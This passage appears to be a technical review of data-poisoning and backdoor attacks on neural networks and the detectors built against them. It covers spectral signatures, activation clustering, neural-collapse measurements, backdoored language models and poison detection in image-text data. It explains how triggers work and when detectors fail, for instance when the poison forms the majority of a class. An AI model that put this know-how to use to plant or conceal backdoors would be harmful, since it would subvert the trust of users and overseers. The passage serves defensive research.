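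In *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*, Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained 108 small language models with different training settings. They mainly measured the effective rank of the final weight matrix, which turns a vector into a score for each possible next token. The best models usually had a high rank, but many high-rank models did poorly and some low-rank ones did well. Larger batches and stronger weight decay (a penalty on large weights) raised the rank without reliably improving performance. The rank of the models' representations varied less and did not reliably predict performance either. Weight decay also differed between supervised and contrastive training in the seven-poison comparison, but it may not affect image representations the way it affects a language model's weights.

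### Rank can rise while an encoder loses features

The most direct test, in *Improving Signals, Declining Encoder* (Kakati, 2026), follows single training runs on synthetic images generated from three known factors. Kakati trained small encoders with LeJEPA, a label-free method that matches two views and spreads the outputs towards a normal distribution, and at each checkpoint tried to recover the factors from the encoder's vectors with linear models. In nine of ten runs with the default settings, recovery improved at first, then abruptly worsened and never returned to its peak, while the loss kept falling and effective rank rose.

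A shrinking mean vector explains only part of the rise. In a closer check of 13 declining runs, effective rank rose in all 13, and it still rose in 11 after Kakati subtracted the mean. The checkpoint with the highest effective rank always came at or after the start of the decline. Choosing it lowered R², the share of a factor's variation that the linear models could predict, by a median of 0.21. LiDAR did about as badly. α-ReQ did better on the declining runs because it moved away from 1, but its checkpoints came too early in runs that kept improving.

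The experiment used one image generator and small encoders. Encoders trained with SimCLR's loss learned nothing from these images, so it is unknown whether contrastive training can decline in the same way. The factors may also remain in the vectors in a form the tests could not detect. Even so, the encoders lost usable features without any poison, and a developer tracking effective rank would have seen steady improvement.

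## Backdoors, where only some images are poisoned

In the usual backdoor attack, the poisoner adds a trigger to a small number of training images from other classes and labels them as the target class. The network still learns to classify ordinary images correctly, but it assigns any image with the trigger to the target class.

### Why averages miss a small group

Suppose that a share ε of the images in the target class carry the trigger. In a large class, the average similarity over all pairs is then

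$$S=(1-\varepsilon)^2S_{\text{clean}}+2\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)S_{\text{mixed}}+\varepsilon^2S_{\text{triggered}}$$

where the three similarities cover pairs of clean images, pairs with one image of each kind, and pairs of triggered images. For example, let them be 0.80, 0.50 and 0.95. With 5% of the class poisoned, within-class similarity falls from 0.80 to 0.77. Averaged over ten classes, only one of them poisoned, the fall is 0.003. The triggered images resemble one another closely, but their pairs make up only 0.25% of the total, and the average moves in the opposite direction from the one expected under an availability poison.

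A backdoor is even harder to detect from clean-poison similarity averaged over the whole dataset, because an image without a trigger is identical to its copy in the poisoned set. If 250 of 50,000 images have a similarity of 0.5 and the rest have 1, the average is 0.9975. Averaging over only the triggered pairs would be informative, but a researcher who can form those pairs already knows the trigger.

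The effect on effective rank follows from a formula by Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*. Let Σ_D and Σ_W be the covariances of the clean and triggered representations in a class, and let Δ be the difference between their means. The covariance of the whole class is

$$\Sigma=(1-\varepsilon)\Sigma_D+\varepsilon\Sigma_W+\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\,\Delta\Delta^\top$$

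The last term adds variance along a single direction. Suppose both groups have a variance of 1 in each of 100 directions, 5% of the images are triggered, and the two means are 11 units apart. The variance along Δ rises from 1 to 6.7, but the squared version of effective rank, computed after subtracting the mean, falls only from 100 to 94. A detector that searches for this direction therefore has a much clearer signal than one that uses effective rank.

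### Spectral signatures step by step

Tran and colleagues built one of the first defences against backdoors on this idea:

1. Train a network on the suspect data.
2. For each label, collect the representations of all images with that label and subtract their mean.
3. Find the direction v along which the centred vectors vary most, using a singular value decomposition.
4. Score each image by the square of its centred vector's coordinate along v.
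5. Remove the images with the highest scores from every class, 1.5 times as many as the assumed maximum number of poisoned images, and retrain from scratch.

The method needs the two groups to be far enough apart. If no direction has a variance above σ² in either group, Tran and colleagues' condition is

$$\|\Delta\|^2\ge\frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon}$$

Some threshold on the distance along v then separates the two groups, with less than a fraction ε of the clean images above it and less than a fraction ε of the triggered images below it. In the proof, the last term of the covariance formula adds so much variance along Δ that v must point in nearly the same direction, with at least two thirds of Δ's squared length along v. Chebyshev's inequality then limits how many images of either group lie far from their own mean. A smaller poisoned share requires a larger gap, about 8σ at 10%, 11σ at 5%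 and 24σ at 1%.

The table shows the contrast between averages and directions on CIFAR-10. For two classes, it gives the length of the mean vector and the two largest singular values, with and without the backdoored images.

| Images in the class | Length of mean | Largest singular value | Second largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 78.75 | 1194 | 1116 |
| Birds and backdoored planes | 78.86 | 1613 | 1207 |
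| Cats | 89.41 | 1017 | 892 |
| Cats and backdoored cars | 89.69 | 1884 | 1031 |

The length of the mean changes by less than 0.4%, while the largest singular value rises by 35% in one case and 85% in the other. The lemma's condition is stricter than these cases required. If 500 of the 5,500 images were poisoned, as in the matching plot, the squared distance between the group means was about 4,600 for birds and 6,500 for cats, whereas the lemma requires about 18,800 and 13,700.

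Tran and colleagues tested eight attacks with 250 poisoned images each, or 5% of a class. After they removed the images flagged as poisoned and retrained the network, triggered images were classified as the target class at most about one percentage point more often than in a clean-trained network. Detection worked best on the most successful backdoors. It missed 57 poisoned images in the attack with a 74.2% success rate before removal and 24 in the one with an 83.3% rate, but none in the four attacks with rates above 97%. When a network relies heavily on the trigger, the trigger probably takes up more of the representation, which makes the poisoned images easier to find.

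The signal comes from the learned representation. The same calculation failed on raw pixels, even without random cropping and flipping. Ranking images by the length of their vectors also failed. The method also worked on a class with more natural variety. When Tran and colleagues merged cats and dogs into a single class of pets, it still found every backdoored car labelled as a pet.

However, the method ranks images without showing whether a class is poisoned. When it assumes that at most 250 images are poisoned, it removes 375 from each of the ten classes, so at least 3,500 of the 3,750 discarded images are clean. It also assumes that the triggered images are a minority of their class. The clean and triggered images lie on opposite sides of the class mean, with the smaller group further away, so if most of the class is triggered, the clean images get the highest scores.

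### Clusters and later detectors

*Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (2018) looks for a separate group instead of a direction. It takes the last hidden layer's outputs for one class, reduces their dimensions, and splits them into two clusters with k-means, which assigns each point to the nearest of a fixed number of centres. The idea is that the network gives clean and triggered images the same label because of different features. It detects features of the target class in clean images, and features of the original class plus the trigger in triggered ones.

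*An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) notes that k-means returns two clusters whether or not the data are poisoned, so the auditor needs a further test to interpret them. The overview adds that subtle triggers, such as a single pixel on CIFAR-10, may not separate well. Tran and colleagues' single-pixel triggers did separate along the top direction, so the method and the training run probably both matter.

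A class's natural variation can also exceed the variation the poison adds, in which case the top direction reflects differences among ordinary images. SPECTRE, a successor to spectral signatures, addresses this by estimating the mean and covariance of the representations in a way that a few outliers can't distort much. It then rescales the representations so that clean images vary about equally in every direction. The scoring formula in *Towards a Defense Against Federated Backdoor Attacks Under Continuous Training* (2022) gives the most weight to directions in which the rescaled representations still vary more than expected. LiDAR, the variant of effective rank described earlier, uses a similar rescaling to discount noise.

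Researchers still use spectral signatures. *SCRUB-FL* (2026) applies them in federated learning, where many parties train a model together. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) tunes them for models of program code, where poisoning 1% of the data was enough for a fully successful attack. *GradSentry* (2026) uses spectral entropy, the logarithm of effective rank, to filter the examples used to fine-tune language models. It computes the entropy separately for each example, from the 16 largest singular values of its gradient, so averaging cannot hide a small poisoned group.

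Other methods look for the target class. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025) computes how far representations have to move before the network predicts each class. This distance is unusually small for the target class, generally more than two standard deviations below the average. *APEX* (2026) adds noise inside the network until little information about the image remains, and finds that backdoored networks then mostly predict the target class. Neither measurement requires knowing which training images are poisoned.

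Separate clusters also appear in language models. *Backdoor Collapse* (2025) plots the final-layer vectors of a backdoored seven-billion-parameter model. Inputs with the trigger form groups clearly separate from ordinary inputs. When the researchers planted a second backdoor, inputs with its trigger clustered close to those with the first trigger.

How far these results generalise is uncertain. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed 183 backdoor defences in *SoK* and found that more than 73% had been tested on CIFAR-10 or on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. In over 3,000 experiments of their own, they found that the effectiveness of defences varied greatly with the dataset, network and attack. Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* that many classical defences work against a reusable patch but have difficulty when the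 trigger differs from image to image. Attackers can also try to make triggered representations hard to separate from clean ones, so finding no outlying group does not prove that a dataset is clean.

### Do backdoors weaken or strengthen neural collapse?

Three studies appear to disagree about whether a backdoor makes classes looser or tighter. In *Trojan Cleansing with Neural Collapse*, Gu, Javidi and colleagues (2024) report that backdoors weaken neural collapse, the gathering of each class around its mean late in training. Every backdoored network they tested was further from collapse than a clean one on at least one measure. They computed the measures on the training data, counting triggered images as members of the target class. The table shows three of these measures for CIFAR-100 and GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs with 43 classes. Higher values mean weaker collapse.

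| Dataset and share of other classes poisoned | Within-class spread | Inequality of classifier weights | Disagreement with nearest mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, clean | 0.892 | 0.009 | 0.00% |
| CIFAR-100, 1% | 0.917 | 0.017 | 0.00% |
| CIFAR-100, 5% | 0.883 | 0.053 | 0.01% |
| GTSRB, clean | 0.157 | 0.180 | 0.00% |
| GTSRB, 5% | 1.348 | 0.217 | 1.74% |
| GTSRB, 10% | 2.254 | 0.258 | 6.91% |
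| GTSRB, 20% | 5.062 | 0.280 | 16.80% |

The spread rises sharply on traffic signs but barely changes on CIFAR-100, where it is slightly lower at 5% poisoning than after clean training. Gu and colleagues found no significant difference in spread on CIFAR-10. The more consistent sign is that the classifier's weights for the target class are shorter than those for the other classes.

These percentages understate how much of the target class is poisoned. Gu and colleagues take images from all the other classes, so poisoning 5% of them in CIFAR-100 adds about 2,475 triggered images to a target class with 500 clean ones. About 83% of the class is triggered, so a method that assumes poisoned images are the minority would fail. The target class also becomes about six times as large as the others. The equal-angle arrangement of neural collapse assumes classes of equal size, so the imbalance alone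 might disturb it. Training a network on clean data with one enlarged class would measure this effect.

*Safety-Efficacy Trade Off* measured triggered and clean images separately on CIFAR-10 with 1% of the data poisoned, and found that the triggered images were more tightly grouped. In each of the ten original classes, their spread was 0.4 to 0.9 times that of the clean images. For the nine non-target classes, the mean of the triggered images was 1.1 to 1.8 from the target class's clean mean, compared with 5.1 to 6.2 without the trigger.

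This result is compatible with Gu and colleagues' finding that the spread hardly changed on CIFAR-10. The clean images of the target class had a spread of 2.2. Pooling 5,000 of them with about 500 triggered images, using the published means and spreads, gives a combined spread of about 2.17. The triggered group is tight, but it is also small and close to the class mean, so it barely lowers the combined spread. A group further away would increase the combined spread even if it were just as tight.

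However, pooling doesn't explain all the changes on traffic signs. The last column of the table averages over classes, so the target class can add at most 1/43, or 2.3 percentage points, to the disagreement. At the poisoning rates where disagreement reached 6.91% and 16.80%, the backdoor, the imbalance or the loss of clean images from other classes must therefore have also affected representations outside the target class.

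The largest reported change comes from *Thinking Wrong in Silence* (Parekh, 2026), which studied language models that reason in internal vectors instead of written text. On true-or-false questions, the usual measure of within-class variation fell from 647,367 in a clean model to 56 in a backdoored one, measured on triggered inputs. This measure divides the variance within classes by the variance between class means. The means also moved far apart, which accounts for part of the fall, though Parekh describes it as a dramatic fall in within-class variance.

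With two classes in fixed proportions, the variance between the class means is proportional to the squared distance between them. Multiplying each ratio by that squared distance therefore gives the within-class variance up to a constant factor. The last column shows the result as a multiple of the clean model's value.

| Model | Backdoor success | Published ratio | Distance between means | Implied within-class variance |
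|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | about 0% | 647,367 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| 1% poisoned | 63% | 983 | 3.53 | 0.47 |
| 5% poisoned | 99.5% | 196 | 7.15 | 0.39 |
| 10% poisoned | 100% | 56 | 14.52 | 0.46 |
| 10% poisoned, after longer training | 99% | 1.0 | 163.4 | 1.03 |

Within-class variance fell by about half in the main comparison, not by a factor of more than 10,000. After longer training, it returned to the clean model's level, even though the ratio had fallen to 1. Nearly all of the change came from the two answers moving farther apart.

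Most of the conflict therefore disappears when clean and triggered inputs are measured separately, and spread within classes is measured separately from distance between classes. Triggered inputs can form a tight group, the class that contains them can become looser, and the ratio of within-class spread to between-class distance can fall because the class means move apart. The evidence for this explanation is indirect, since the three studies used different networks and data, and none reports all these quantities for one backdoored network.

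Parekh also reports a case where a stronger backdoor was harder to detect. The test used the top singular direction, and its score is the probability of ranking a random triggered input above a random clean one, so guessing gives 0.5. The score rose from 0.85 with 1% poisoning to 0.99 with 5%, then fell to 0.59 with 10%. Parekh attributes the drop to the top direction having come to reflect the ordinary difference between true and false answers. A classifier trained on known clean and triggered examples still separated them perfectly, so the signal was still in the vectors but was no longer their largest source of variation.

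### Singular values in contrastive encoders

In contrastive training, the loss pushes the vectors of different images apart, so a tight group of them is more unusual. Chen, Gui and colleagues (2025) studied backdoored contrastive encoders in *Backdooring Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning by Noisy Alignment* and interpreted small singular values of the representation matrix as a sign of reduced rank and collapse.

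Their analysis divides a triggered image's vector into a part α along the direction u of a target-class image and a remainder r at right angles to it. The cosine similarity between the triggered and target vectors is

$$\cos=\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{\alpha^2+\|r\|^2}}$$

Training can increase this similarity by increasing α, shrinking r, or both. Shrinking r removes information about the original object, so images of different objects end up with similar vectors. Chen and colleagues tracked triggered images through training and found this kind of collapse in the directions other than the target's.

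The result concerns only the triggered images, which make up at most 0.5% of the training data in the attacks studied, so they could hardly change the effective rank of the whole dataset. Even within the triggered group, small singular values do not always mean a low effective rank, because effective rank ignores overall scale. But for vectors of fixed length, the squared singular values have a fixed total, so if most of them shrink, a few must grow and the effective rank falls.

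### Relations between image-text pairs

*TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) suggests that some poisons in image-text data are easier to find by comparing examples than by judging each one alone. The study tested how well various features separated poisoned image-text pairs from clean ones, using weak, intermediate and full-strength versions of five attacks, with the same number of poisoned examples in each version.

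The most common feature for single pairs is the CLIP score, which measures how well a text matches its image. Another feature, neighbour disagreement, uses the rest of the data. It compares two routes from a given pair, one going to similar images and then to pairs with similar texts, and the other taking these steps in the opposite order. The feature is large if the routes lead to different examples, which can happen when a poisoned pair links an image of one concept to text about another. Other features count repeated phrases or measure whether pairs with similar images also have similar texts.

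The table shows the share of full-strength poisons that each approach detected when it wrongly flagged 5% of clean pairs. The last column uses the best of six such features for each attack.

| Attack | Success: weak, intermediate, full | CLIP score | Best relation between examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadCLIP | 8%, 35%, 70% | 2% | 28% |
| Shadowcast | 10%, 55%, 97% | 2% | 90% |
| MP-Nav | 9%, 47%, 94% | 10% | 80% |
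| Text-guided backdoor | 9%, 56%, 80% | 12% | 100% |
| Concept-guided backdoor | 10%, 50%, 100% | 13% | 58% |

The poisoned pairs also moved further from the clean ones on these features as the attacks became stronger. The number of poisoned pairs stayed the same, so the change reflects what the pairs contained. The best feature differed between attacks, though, and an auditor would not know in advance which one to use. The density of similar images around a pair's image, a feature that Li and colleagues expected to fail, detected 75% of the MP-Nav poisons.

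TraceGuard combines the rankings from the six features. Across 19 attacks, it removed on average 98.4% of poisoned pairs and 5.4% of clean ones. On unpoisoned data, it still removed 5–10% of pairs from single-source datasets and 20% from a mixture of sources, so a flagged group is not proof of poisoning. In one attack, it removed 91% of the poisoned pairs, but the attack still succeeded on the trained model 94% of the time.

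All these features come from fixed, pretrained encoders, not from a model trained on the suspect data. They describe relations in the dataset and can't show whether a particular encoder has learned the poison. In this respect they resemble the simple detectors for availability poisons more than they do the three representation statistics.

### What carries over to availability poisons

The covariance formula also shows why spectral signatures do not suit availability poisons. If every image in a class carries the pattern, ε is 1 and the last term is zero. The pattern moves the whole class, leaving no outlying group. Within-class similarity is more useful for availability poisons than for backdoors, because both images in every pair carry the pattern.

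If 80% of a class carries an availability poison, the term is no longer zero, but the clean images are the minority. They lie four times as far from the class mean along Δ as the poisoned images, so they score about 16 times as high if the difference between the groups dominates. Removing the highest-scoring images would discard the ones from which the network can still learn about objects.

Clean-poison similarity also works for backdoors when clean and poisoned versions of the same images are available. However, a low value can occur even when the encoder represents clean images well, because a trigger can move an image's vector all the way to another class.

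Measuring clean and poisoned images separately is also useful in both settings. An auditor who has trusted clean images of the same classes, but not the originals of the poisoned images, could compare the means and spreads of the two groups in the suspect encoder. Images from different sources also differ for reasons unrelated to poisoning, so the auditor would need to repeat the comparison in an encoder trained on clean data.
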